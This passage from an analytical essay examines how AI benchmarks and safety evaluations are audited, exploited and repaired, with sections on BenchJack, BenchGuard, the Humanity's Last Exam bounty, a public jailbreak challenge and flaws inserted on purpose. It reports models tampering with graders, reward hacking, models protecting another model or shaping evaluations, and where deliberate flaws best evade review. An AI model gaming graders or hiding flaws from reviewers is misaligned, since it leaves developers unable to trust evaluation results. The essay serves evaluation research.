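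Watching ordinary models take a test has the same limitation. *OWE-Bench* (2026) reviews all 2,912 attempts by 14 models on a benchmark of engineering tasks whose grader runs separately from the agent. Only eight scores came from exploits, and removing them changed no model's rank. The researchers still warn that seeing no exploit attempts does not prove that none occurred.

Repairs can also reduce the attacker's score by making a benchmark unfair. For example, a grader that rejects every answer cannot be exploited. One repair to OSWorld gives a score of zero on any task whose reference answer comes from the agent's own machine, so an honest model would fail those tasks too. Another accepts an agent's statement that a task is impossible only after the agent has taken at least three other actions, so a model that recognises the problem immediately and says so would fail.

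*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a loop with a third agent, which checks that a legitimate solution still passes after each repair. BenchJack's loop has only an attacker and a repairer, so anyone using it should run known-good solutions on the repaired benchmark before trusting a low exploitation rate.

### The same model on both sides

Claude Code both attacked and repaired the benchmarks. If it fails to recognise some kind of flaw, it won't exploit or remove it, so the reported rate can fall to zero while the flaw remains. Models from different developers also share many mistakes, but an attacker from another developer might still find new flaws. BenchJack can run on OpenAI's Codex, so an obvious next test would be to use Codex to attack the repaired versions of WebArena and OSWorld.

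The researchers who built the three-agent loop did a partial check of this kind. They ran all three agents on Gemini 3 Flash, then attacked the repaired tests with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. A stronger attacker may find flaws that were too difficult for the first one to find, but two Gemini models may still share blind spots.

BenchJack would still be limited by its list of flaws if it used a different model. *BenchShield* (2026) compares a rival tool with BenchJack on three benchmarks and reports that BenchJack's coverage depends on how well a benchmark's flaws match a fixed catalogue. On Terminal-Bench 3, repeated runs gave consistent results because BenchJack kept finding the same limited set of problems. The researchers have an interest in showing that their tool is better, but the point is plausible. Like evaluation authors who share a brief, two attackers given the same eight classes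 may both miss a flaw that the list leaves out.

### Whether models use the flaws

The Berkeley group does not claim that models exploit these flaws in ordinary testing, and some of its attacks may be too difficult for a model to invent during a test. BenchJack establishes only the first of three claims that *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) separates: that a shortcut exists, that an agent used it, and that the resulting score overstates the agent's ability.

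One reason for the gap is that BenchJack reads the grading code before it attacks, which a model under test often can't do. In the study of the three-agent loop, frontier models that couldn't see the grading code could exploit 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%) from five benchmarks. That is far below BenchJack's near-perfect scores, although the two studies used different sets of tasks.

Models sometimes exploit a grader without being asked to. Buntz recounts METR's 2025 finding that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tampered with their graders. On certain tasks where the model could see the scoring function, this happened in every attempt. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports more recent figures from CheatBench, a Center for AI Safety benchmark that puts the probability of cheating at 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 78% for Grok. Because models differ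 this much, a flaw in a benchmark could change their ranking as well as raise their scores.

### Tests that survive attack and still mislead

BenchJack looks for unearned passes, so it will not detect a test that fails good work. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After they corrected them, scores rose by up to 12 percentage points across 19 agents, which suggests that the old version had rejected correct solutions. The agents' ranking hardly changed.

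A test can also accept inadequate work from an agent that attempts the task in good faith, without attacking the grader. *TestJack* (2026) describes an audit of 4,487 passing attempts on coding benchmarks. For 1,545 of them (34%), the researchers could write another test, based on the task's stated requirements, that the reference solution passed and the agent's solution failed. Some requirements are never stated in the task. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four project maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written code changes as they would real contributions, and would have rejected many that passed the automated tests.

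An attack of this kind is even less likely to reveal that an evaluation measures the wrong thing. A developer could fix every flaw BenchJack found in the refund test without changing the test's narrow definition of deception, because the grader is working as designed when it passes a model that misleads using only true statements.

It is also less clear what counts as an unearned score in a safety evaluation. A support assistant that never answers a question tells no lies, so it would pass the refund test without doing any work. The assistant is useless, but the verdict that it doesn't deceive customers is correct. A more suitable attack would take an assistant known to deceive customers and try to get it judged honest. For that, the attacker would need a definition of deception that did not come from the developer.

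## Model panels that audit benchmarks, and the cost of human review

A working attack proves that a grader gives unearned marks, but it won't expose a task whose instructions name the wrong data file. Finding that error requires comparing the instructions with the reference solution. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, a tool that uses language models to make such comparisons. It writes reports of suspected flaws, and an expert then has to decide which flaws are real.

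### Comparing the parts of a task

BenchGuard is meant for benchmarks where an agent has to produce a working program or a file of results. For each task, a model receives the instructions, the reference solution, the grading code and a description of the environment. Following a single long prompt, it determines what the task requires, then checks whether the reference solution meets those requirements and whether the grading code measures them. It also looks for missing instructions, wrong file paths and missing software. Finally, it merges reports of problems that one repair would fix. Each report cites the relevant lines and gives a severity and a confidence score.

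Five models each audited every task separately: Gemini 3.0 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers then pooled the reports. This applies the idea behind redundant authorship to reviewing.

Tu and colleagues designed the tool around a common human mistake. People who have written a solution tend to think their choices are obvious and leave them out of the instructions. For example, one task in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, tells the agent to list drugs as SMILES strings, a text notation for molecules, but the grading code looks for names such as "Foscarnet". A reviewer has to read the instructions and the grading code together to notice the mismatch.

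Nine subject experts helped validate ScienceAgentBench over several rounds, but the BenchGuard audit still found 12 defects, all of which the benchmark's creators confirmed. The list includes only defects the audit found, so it can't show how many the audit missed. Of the 12, Opus 4.6 found 10 by itself, each of the other four models found 7, and the five together found 11. When the models could also read programs that agents had written for the tasks, they found all 12 between them.

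### What each added model contributed

BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, provides a more independent measure. Experts had re-reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17, and Tu and colleagues divided those revisions into 24 issues. The five models together reported 20 of the 24 (83.3%), and the whole audit cost $14.38. Several of the researchers work for Phylo, the company that published the revised tasks, but they say the experts worked independently of BenchGuard.

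The 83.3% figure depends on which model judges the matches and how strictly a match is defined. A Gemini model decided whether a report and an expert's revision described the same problem. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the panel found 19 of the 24 issues, and with Sonnet 4.6 it found 17. Including reports that identified the right area but not the exact fault brings the total to 23 or 24 with all three judges.

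Individually, Opus 4.6 found 13 issues, GPT-5.4 found 12, Gemini 3.0 Flash found 11, Gemini 3.1 Pro found nine and Sonnet 4.6 found eight. Fifteen of the issues were found by at least two models, and 11 by at least three. These totals are enough to calculate the average number of issues that a panel of each size would find, across all possible panels drawn from the five models.

| Models in the panel | Average issues found, out of 24 | Added by the last model |
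|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6 | |
| 2 | about 15.3 | about 4.7 |
| 3 | 17.6 | about 2.3 |
| 4 | 19 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 20 | 1 |

A second reviewer is clearly worth having, while a fifth finds one more issue on average. If the models had missed issues independently at their individual rates, the five together would have missed about one of the 24 issues, but they missed four. The sample is small, but the result fits the earlier finding that nine models were worth only about two independent judges.

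Taking a vote would have defeated the purpose of the panel. Keeping only the issues that three or more models reported would have left 11, fewer than Opus 4.6 found alone. Some kinds of flaw were reported by only one model. For example, GPT-5.4 made all seven reports that a BIXBench grader was biased towards one way of solving a task. A report cites evidence that an expert can check, so it doesn't need support from other models. But a developer who accepts reports from all the models also has to deal with their mistakes.

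### How many reports were wrong

The five models made 383 reports about the 50 BIXBench tasks, counting repeats. Of these, 111 at least partly matched an issue the experts had raised. Tu and colleagues sorted the other 272 by hand.

| Reports that matched no expert revision | Number |
|---|---|
| General complaints about grading, with no demonstrated harm | 112 |
| Objections to defensible scientific choices | 48 |
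| Requests for information the agent already had | 44 |
| Valid clarifications that would not affect scores | 44 |
| Strong evidence of a contradiction that changes the answer | 24 |

On this count, 204 of the 383 reports (53%) were wrong or pointless. With the harmless clarifications included, an expert could ignore 65% of the reports.

The 24 strong reports concerned only five tasks. In one, the reference solution silently discards two samples that the instructions never mention. All five models reported this, but the experts had not. In another, the grading code removes a minus sign from the answer. Tu and colleagues call these possible flaws because nobody independent has confirmed them. They also sorted the reports themselves, and had an interest in finding their tool's extra reports useful.

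### One agent and 168 benchmarks

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) appeared a month after BenchGuard and introduced Auto Benchmark Audit, a tool that relies on longer investigation by a single model. One agent collects a benchmark's files, and another inspects each task by running commands and searching the code. The inspecting agent can work from the task's files alone or also read records of earlier attempts at the task. The main study used Claude Opus 4.7.

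The agent judges severity by estimating whether most of a hypothetical group of five experienced developers, given only the instructions, could produce a solution that the tests accept. An issue is minor if they could do so with some deliberate work, and major if no amount of expertise would make up for what is missing or wrong.

The researchers applied the tool to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Working from the files alone, it reported major issues in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. Major issues were least common in mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%), and most common in safety and alignment benchmarks (42.2%), where about half of the issues concerned grading. Rates varied widely among the safety benchmarks. The tool reported major issues in 12 of the 150 tasks in DeceptionBench and in 115 of the 116 in PrefCleanBench. A rate near 100% may come from one flaw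 that every task shares, or from a rubric that doesn't suit the benchmark.

To check precision, the researchers reviewed samples of the reports by hand.

| Sample | Reports checked | Exactly right | At least partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major issues, 12 well-known benchmarks | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Minor issues, same benchmarks | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Major issues in SWE-bench Verified, using records of attempts | 25 | 92% | 96% |

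None of the 12 benchmarks came from the safety or medical groups, which had the highest rates of reported issues. The 42.2% for safety is therefore an AI system's estimate, with little human checking.

The tool also misses flaws. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had fixed 21 issues without seeing the audit, and the tool found 14 of them exactly. It found 15 of the 24 BIXBench issues using Opus 4.6, while BenchGuard found 13 with the same model and about 15 with an average pair of its models combined. In SWE-bench Verified, the audit of the files alone reported major issues in only 21 tasks, whereas OpenAI's engineers had found 82 flawed tasks by studying those that o3 failed. The overall figure of 25.7% could therefore be too high because some reports are wrong, or too low because the tool misses flaws.

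### Scores without the flagged tasks

Wang and colleagues recalculated published scores after removing the tasks their tool had flagged. The average score rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Much of the increase came from removing tasks with only minor issues. The scores of the two leading systems on SWE-bench Verified both rose from 79.2% to 90.8% when the researchers removed every flagged task, but only to 84.1% when they removed the tasks with major issues.

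A higher score after tasks are removed is weak evidence that those tasks were broken. Suppose a model solves 400 of 500 tasks, for a score of 80%. If an auditor removes 60 tasks, 50 of which the model failed, the new score is 390 out of 440, or 89%. The score would rise just as much if all 60 tasks were sound but difficult. The auditing agent in this analysis could also read records of earlier attempts, so it might have just flagged the tasks that agents failed. Wang and colleagues found that it also flagged many tasks that agents had passed, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation.

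Changes in ranking are harder to dismiss, because removing tasks that are difficult for everyone should affect all systems similarly. The top three systems on SWE-bench Verified kept their places after the researchers removed every flagged task, but one system lower down rose eight places and another fell eight. But many of these systems had nearly equal scores, so small changes were enough to reorder them.

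### The cost of checking a report

BenchGuard's $14.38 covers only the models' work. If the panel's findings on 50 tasks come to 40 separate reports after somebody has merged the duplicates, and an expert who costs $100 an hour needs half an hour to settle each one, the expert works for 20 hours and costs $2,000. That is 139 times as much as the models. The 40 reports, the half hour and the $100 rate are assumptions.

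The share of false reports doesn't change this total, but it does change what the developer gets for the money.

| Share of reports that are false | Real flaws among 40 reports | Spent on false reports | Total cost per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30 | $500 | $67 |
| 50% | 20 | $1,000 | $101 |
| 65% | 14 | $1,300 | $144 |
| 90% | 4 | $1,800 | $504 |

The major issues that Wang and colleagues checked on well-known benchmarks would fall near the first row, because 27% were not exactly right. BenchGuard's reports on BIXBench would fall in the third row if we count the harmless clarifications as false.

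The half hour is the least certain assumption. Tu and colleagues sorted their 272 unmatched reports in under an hour, or about 13 seconds each, because most were easy to dismiss. The matched reports concerned 23 of the experts' issues, and the strong unmatched ones concerned five more problems. An hour of sorting plus half an hour on each of these 28 problems would cost $1,500 at the same wage, while half an hour on each of the 383 reports would cost $19,150. The lower figure is optimistic because Tu and colleagues already knew which reports matched the experts' revisions and didn't have to sort those.

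A wrong report can also be persuasive. In one task from Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use, an agent had to find the best source for each of 20 AI models, with official websites and news ranked above official code repositories. Auto Benchmark Audit reported that the only accepted source for Stable Diffusion 1.5 was a private individual's copy of the code, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. The report cited the exact lines, but the human reviewer disagreed with it. A reviewer needs more than 13 seconds to decide such a case, because it means reading the instructions, the answer key and the grading code, then judging whether the objection matters.

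The cost of adding a model therefore depends mainly on how long an expert takes to sort its reports. The average BenchGuard model cost about $3 and made 77 reports, and the fifth model on a panel found one additional issue. Finding that issue would add roughly $28 in wages if the expert sorted the new reports as quickly as Tu and colleagues did, or about $3,800 if each report took half an hour. Merging duplicates before the expert sees them would save most of that money, since later models largely repeat what earlier ones reported.

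The difference is even greater for a large audit. Wang and colleagues estimate that their tool costs about $0.60 per task, or roughly $20,000 for all 34,285. It reported 14,024 major issues. Checking them at half an hour each would take about 7,000 hours and cost $700,000. The researchers checked 56 of these issues, or 0.4%. Benchmark maintainers may also be slow to confirm what an audit finds. BenchGuard produced 114 likely findings for a benchmark called ProgramBench. The maintainers confirmed some of them but had not published a corrected version by the time Tu and colleagues finished their paper.

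A developer could pay outside reviewers only for flaws that turn out to be real, so reviewers would earn nothing for false reports. The developer would still have to pay somebody to judge the reports.

### When review falls behind

Companies have already seen AI systems produce work faster than people can check it. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, an active developer was writing 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025.

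The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment grew by about two-thirds, much closer to the growth in reviewers than to the growth in code. When the workload doubled, the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

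The researchers found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The company didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and developers didn't make unusually many repairs after AI-written changes. The researchers warn that these measures miss hidden defects, system failures and code that is hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and set no limit on its use.

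Automated review may not reduce the burden on the remaining human reviewers. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. The typical respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. Developers who used AI for reviewing did not report less difficulty keeping up, although the most overloaded developers may have been the most likely to use it. Respondents found it more helpful when the company set aside time and resources for review and when authors did more checking before requesting a review. An AI that writes evaluations could likewise correct obvious faults before an expert reads the audit, as long as somebody also checks the corrections.

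Reviewing an evaluation is like reviewing software because much of the material is code and few people have the expertise to judge it. But a company usually writes far fewer evaluations than pull requests, so it can spend more time on each, and each may affect a decision to release a model. When a faulty program is silently approved, it often crashes or annoys a customer, and then somebody repairs it. If the refund test passes a deceptive model, though, nothing crashes, and the developer sees the same result as for an honest model. A flat rate of reversals would therefore be even less reassuring for evaluations than it was for this company's software.

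### Another author or another reviewer

Suppose the developer of the refund test has paid for one audit and can afford either another reviewer or another author. Adding a model to the panel costs a few dollars, plus the time needed to settle any new reports. A second AI-written deception test may also cost little to produce, but it could contain as many flaws as the first. If auditing it produces another 40 reports, the expert's time costs a further $2,000. The developer must then run both tests on the same models and investigate any differences in the results. If the results differ for five models and each difference takes four hours to explain, that adds $2,000, for a total of about $4,000. A human author who needs four hours per task would cost $20,000 for 50 tasks, before any review. These times are also assumptions, but a second author would have to work very quickly to cost less than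 a second reviewer.

A reviewer's report is also easier to act on than conflicting verdicts from two tests, because it points to a specific line. A panel like BenchGuard could find the refund test's faulty keyword search in minutes. If the only clue were that the refund test disagreed with a test about skipped steps in programming, finding the same fault could take days.

The refund test's narrow definition of deception is harder for a panel to catch, because BenchGuard checks mainly for contradictions and the test applies the definition consistently. Models can notice some vague definitions. Most of the experts' revisions to BIXBench concerned missing or ambiguous instructions, and the panel found most of these problems, but it could compare the instructions with a reference solution that used one specific meaning. The only issue that no model identified even partly was the unclear definition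 of "frequency ratio".

The developer should therefore pay for a second reviewer first, because even an excellent definition is useless if the grader is broken. After that, a second author would probably add more than a third or fourth reviewer, particularly for a concept as disputed as deception. That author needn't write all 50 tasks. A definition and ten sample tasks would cost $4,000 at four hours per task. The developer could compare them with the first author's before paying for a second environment and grader.

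## Humanity's Last Exam: paying people to find flaws

In 2025 the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI offered to pay members of the public who found real errors in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions in more than a hundred subjects, from quantum mechanics to classical ballet. They had already paid people to write the questions, and those payments also affected the exam's quality. The exam measures academic knowledge, not safety, and was written by people rather than AI.

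### Prizes for questions that models fail

Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question entered the exam could also become a co-author of the paper.

Before an author could submit a question, several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, tried to answer it. If the question had a short exact answer, every model had to fail. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model answered correctly, since that might be a lucky guess. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this screening.

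Reviewers with graduate degrees then assessed the questions in two rounds. In the first, one to three reviewers scored each question and suggested improvements. In the second, the organisers and expert reviewers chose the questions for the exam. But reviewers did not have to verify an author's full solution if that would take more than five minutes. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. For questions this specialised, reviewers probably accepted many answers without fully verifying them.

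The screening also favoured questions with wrong answers. If the author's answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, and the question goes forward. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answers and that no model gave the same wrong answer as the author. All 3,500 would pass, and they would make up 27% of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers. The 5% is an assumption, and some attempts were probably new versions of an earlier question, but any screening of this kind raises the share of wrong answers. Stronger models raise it further because they eliminate more of the questions with correct answers.

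An author could benefit from an honest mistake. When four models reject an answer, the author has good reason to check it again, but the rules gave the author a reason to see the disagreement as a success. A wrong answer helped a question qualify, though it did not guarantee any money because the organisers chose the prize-winners for quality. They could have weakened this incentive by paying only after another expert had reached the same answer without seeing the author's.

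### The bounty for errors

The first public version had 3,000 questions, according to Scale AI. The organisers asked the public to report errors, then began paying for reports to encourage people to look for subtler problems. This bounty closed on March 21, 2025.

Only major errors in a question or its answer qualified, so typos earned nothing. If several people reported the same error, the organisers rewarded only the first. They disqualified anyone who posted an error publicly. They alone decided whether a report was valid, how severe the error was and how much to pay, and a valid report did not guarantee a reward. Some terms, such as a clause excluding issues that require insider access or a user's login details, look borrowed from software security.

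Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that the exam had 2,700 public questions before the final clean-up and 2,500 after it, on April 3, 2025. The organisers removed every error that the bounty had correctly identified. They also removed questions that models could answer only with a web search, if a person confirmed that the answer was easy to find online. They replaced some of these questions from a reserve, so they must have removed more than 200 in total. The net change does not show how many of those removals came from the bounty.

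Models' scores stayed similar after the clean-up, but this is weak evidence of how well it worked, because the models were failing nearly every question. For example, a model that answered 216 of 2,700 questions correctly would score 8.0%, and removing 200 questions it failed would raise its score to only 8.6%.

### What the bounty left behind

Four months after the bounty closed, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for reading scientific papers, published a check of the exam's chemistry and biology answers. One of its agents and outside experts checked the answers to 321 text-only questions against the published literature. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly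 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the contradicted share at about 29%, or roughly 93 questions. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that passed its check.

The organisers replied in a later version of their paper. They had several experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and let the question writers respond to objections. The experts still disagreed with about 18% of the answers. If the organisers had counted every question that even one expert objected to, the figure would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's result.

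Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers across the whole exam. They audited 300 questions before release, removed or revised others with similar problems, and then audited a new sample of 300. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so experts could plausibly disagree with the answers to between 280 and 490 of the 2,500 questions.

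The two sides partly disagree about what counts as an error. Phan and colleagues argue that some answers come from contributors' own experiments and may not appear in any paper. One reviewer may know of a decades-old paper that the others have missed, and some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. These are good reasons not to treat every conflict with the literature as a mistake. But the organisers' own rules required answers that experts would accept, and an answer that nobody else can check is a poor basis for grading even if it is right. Contributors also had their names on the exam, which gave them a reason to defend their answers. The drop from 25% to 18% therefore includes objections that were wrong and possibly some that contributors argued away without refuting.

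### Two corrected versions

*Nature* published the exam in January 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), still with 2,500 questions. A month later, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) published a corrected version in *HLE-Verified*. They work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models are tested on the exam.

Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, and several models attempted each question eight times. Alibaba's own experts then decided which questions were sound. When a question was flawed but repairable, two more teams of experts separately proposed corrections, and Alibaba's experts chose between them or combined them. In the end, 668 questions passed unchanged, 1,143 needed revision and 689 remained uncertain.

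Only 27% of the exam therefore passed as written, but this figure makes the exam look worse than it is. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which does not affect scores. Alibaba also classified questions as uncertain when it had no reliable way to check them, as in much of the humanities.

Zhai and colleagues tested seven models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections, and the scores allow a better estimate of the errors that matter. The models gained 30 to 40 percentage points on items whose question or answer had changed, and 8 to 12 points on the whole text-only exam. For five of the seven models, the overall gain was 26% of the gain on the changed items, which implies that about 26% of the text-only items had a corrected question or answer. The organisers' estimate of 15.4% is much lower, perhaps because Alibaba also corrected formatting faults that an expert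 might ignore.

After the corrections, every model did better on the corrected questions than on the exam as a whole. Grok 4.1 scored 43% on them and 29% overall, and GPT-5.2 scored 52% and 43%. Many of these questions may have looked hard only because their answers were wrong. Or, because models helped propose the corrections, some of the new answers may repeat a mistake that models share. The order of the seven models did not change, and Alibaba's own model gained no more than its rivals.

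The organisers maintain a corrected version of their own called HLE-Rolling. Scale Labs describes the edition of September 17, 2026, as the product of a year of internal checks and feedback from outside experts. Because the organisers also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a private set, comparing a model's old and new scores won't show how much the errors mattered. The leading score on the original exam is now 54.8%. If the disputed 15.4% of answers are all wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 85%.

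### What each payment rule rewards

The simplest bounty pays the same amount for every flaw. Suppose it pays $100, and a reviewer can find an obvious flaw in ten minutes and a subtle one in ten hours. The reviewer would earn $600 an hour looking for obvious flaws and $10 an hour looking for subtle ones.

Paying only the first person to report a flaw reduces the difference, but not by enough. If 20 reviewers find the same obvious flaw and each is equally likely to be first, each earns $5 on average for ten minutes' work, or $30 an hour. The subtle flaw would have to pay $300 to match that rate. If it pays less, many reviewers will compete to report flaws that a single careful reader would have found.

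Paying more for severe flaws directs reviewers towards the ones that matter, but someone then has to judge severity. Software companies have long had this problem with security reports. *BountyBench* (2025) describes these reports as often unclear or incomplete, so settling one can take weeks or months of messages. For Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers verified every report by hand and consulted the question's author where appropriate.

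The judge may also have an interest in the result. The organisers owned the exam and paid the rewards, so each report they accepted cost them money and drew attention to a mistake. They may have judged every report fairly, but a reviewer considering spending ten hours on a disputed question could not be sure of being paid, even for a correct objection. The organisers promised to publish a list of the reports under review and those that qualified, which would help outsiders judge their decisions.

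A developer can make judging easier by paying for demonstrations of flaws, such as an assistant that deceives customers and still passes the refund test. Running the test would confirm that the assistant passes, so judges would only need to decide whether it deceives customers.

### Paying people to break models

In a much larger paid challenge from March 8 to April 6, 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute invited the public to make 22 anonymous AI models misbehave in 44 specified ways, such as revealing a secret or using a tool for a forbidden purpose. Gray Swan (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 succeeded. The 161 winners shared $171,800 in prizes, or about $2.77 per success, not counting the cost of running the challenge and judging the entries.

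Successes were easy to achieve partly because the organisers had defined them in advance and an automated judge could recognise most of them. The same trick may also have worked on many models. The five leading contestants tied at 924 distinct breaks, counting each pairing of a model and a behaviour once, so the organisers had to rank them by speed. Since 924 is 44 × 21, each had probably produced all 44 behaviours in 21 of the 22 models.

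Contestants could win separate prizes for being the first to break a particular pairing and for finding harmless requests that a model refused. These prizes partly corrected for the attraction of easy targets, since contestants couldn't win them by repeating what others had done.

A successful break shows that a model can be made to misbehave, but not that the list of 44 behaviours is good or that the judge applies it correctly. Contestants could gain from the judge's faults, because a harmless reply that it mistook for a break earned the same credit as a real one. Staff at the UK institute reviewed appeals by hand, but contestants have no reason to appeal against a mistake in their favour, so appeals reveal real breaks that the judge missed but not its false positives.

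Neither this challenge nor the exam's bounty paid people to find faults in the design of a safety evaluation. A bounty for such faults would need broader rules than the exam's, which excluded "theoretical or highly speculative" issues. Those rules might well have excluded a complaint that the refund test defines deception too narrowly.

### Estimating the flaws that two teams missed

The number of flaws people find through a bounty does not show how many remain. Two teams that search separately can provide an estimate, with a method biologists use to count fish. The biologists catch some fish, mark them and release them, then count how many fish in a second catch are marked. Software engineers have adapted the method to estimate how many faults remain after they inspect a program.

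Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in an evaluation, a second team finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20 flaws, or half. If it is equally good at finding all the other flaws, its 15 must be half of the total, so there are about 30. In general,

estimated total = (flaws found by team A × flaws found by team B) / flaws found by both.

The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30 flaws. Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different flaws, so an estimated five remain.

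The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. If the teams had found 12 flaws in common, the estimate would be 25 in total, with two not yet found. With eight in common, it would be 37.5, with about ten not yet found. Somebody must also decide when two reports describe the same flaw, and in a small evaluation a few such decisions can change the estimate.

A bigger problem is that teams tend to notice the same things. Suppose the evaluation also has 20 subtle flaws that neither team would see. The counts are still 20, 15 and 10, so the estimate is still 30, but there are actually 50 flaws and 25 of them remain.

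Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning about programs explains why the estimate tends to be too low. Let d be the proportion of possible teams that would find a given flaw, and N the true number of flaws. Two teams chosen at random each find N × E[d] flaws on average, and both find N × E[d²] of the same ones. Putting these averages into the formula gives

estimated total ≈ N × E[d]² / E[d²] = N × E[d]² / (E[d]² + Var(d)).

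This equals N only if every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose there are 100 flaws, and each team has an 80% chance of finding each of 50 flaws and a 20% chance of finding each of the other 50. Each team then finds 50 on average, with 34 in common, so the estimate is about 74. The teams have found 66 different flaws between them, so the estimate implies that about eight remain, when 34 actually do.

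In the BenchGuard audit of BIXBench, one model found 10.6 issues on average and a pair found about 15.3, so the two models in a pair had about 5.9 in common. From these averages, the formula estimates a total of about 19 issues, with about four still to find. In fact, an average pair had missed nearly nine of the experts' 24 issues.

The estimate can also be too high. If one team reads only the grading code and the other checks only the subject matter, they will find few of the same flaws even if both are thorough. If the teams in the first example had found only two flaws in common, the formula would have given a total of 150. Both teams need to search the whole evaluation for the method to work.

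None of the reviews of Humanity's Last Exam was set up to estimate how many flaws everyone had missed. Such an estimate depends on duplicate reports, which the bounty discouraged. The two repair teams at Alibaba worked separately, but on questions already identified as flawed, so comparing their work would show only how often they agreed on a correction. The organisers could get an estimate cheaply by giving the same few hundred questions to two groups of experts and recording what each group finds before they talk.

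### Planting known flaws

A developer can check the two-team estimate by planting known flaws in the evaluation before the review and counting how many the teams find. In the first example, the teams seemed to have found 25 of 30 flaws, or 83%. Suppose the developer had also planted ten flaws and the teams together found only five. If the real flaws are as hard to find as the planted ones, the teams found about half of those too, so about 25 real flaws remain.

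Ten planted flaws can warn a developer that something is wrong, but they are too few for a precise estimate. If reviewers find five of them, the true detection rate could be from about 20% to 80%, which would put the total number of flaws between about 30 and 125. A more precise estimate would require planting several dozen, which takes expert time. The planted flaws belong only in the review copy, so that none remain in the finished evaluation.

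Planted flaws also have to be as hard to find as real ones. Someone who invents them quickly will probably produce obvious contradictions, and reviewers who catch them all will seem better than they are. Mistakes from earlier versions are more realistic, so the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam could put some of the errors they have corrected back into a copy and give it to reviewers who have not seen the corrections. But somebody has already found those errors, so they are probably easier to find than the ones that remain, and the detection rate would still be somewhat too high.

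Planted flaws could also help a bounty. The developer already knows that they are real and how serious they are, so nobody has to adjudicate them before paying. Telling reviewers that the evaluation contains some subtle flaws with high rewards gives them a reason to keep looking after the obvious ones are gone.

A high detection rate applies only to the kinds of flaw the developer planted. If reviewers of the refund test find every planted fault in the grading code, the developer learns nothing about whether they would question the definition of deception. To test that, the developer would have to give them a version with a deliberately narrow definition. A developer who hasn't noticed that the original definition is too narrow may not think to do this.

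## Flaws inserted on purpose

The flaws that auditors have found in published benchmarks appear to be honest mistakes, but an author could also want an evaluation to mislead. A person may gain from a product's release, and an AI system may come out of training with a tendency to protect itself or another model from change. Anthropic has published case studies in which models acted on their own motives and against users' instructions, for example by protecting another model or trying to shape an evaluation.

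An author who inserts a flaw on purpose chooses one that favours the result they want and, if they are careful, puts it where review is weakest. Honest mistakes can occur in any part of an evaluation, and many make a model look worse than it is.

### Average detection and the weakest point

Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the faults in graders but only 20% of the faults in what an evaluation measures, such as an incomplete definition of deception. If honest authors make both kinds of mistake equally often, reviewers miss 45% of them overall. An author who wants a flaw to survive review will put it in the definition, where the same reviewers miss 80% of flaws.

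A developer who worries only about honest mistakes should try to raise the average detection rate, but the lowest rate matters more against deliberate flaws. Suppose the reviewers spend less time on the grader and more on the definition, so that they catch 60% of grader faults and 45% of definition faults. They would then catch slightly fewer honest mistakes but more than twice as many deliberate flaws.

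The developer could also choose at random between a programmer, who catches 90% of grader faults and 20% of definition faults, and a subject expert, whose rates are the reverse. An author who doesn't know which of them will review the evaluation can't tell which type of fault the reviewer is more likely to miss.

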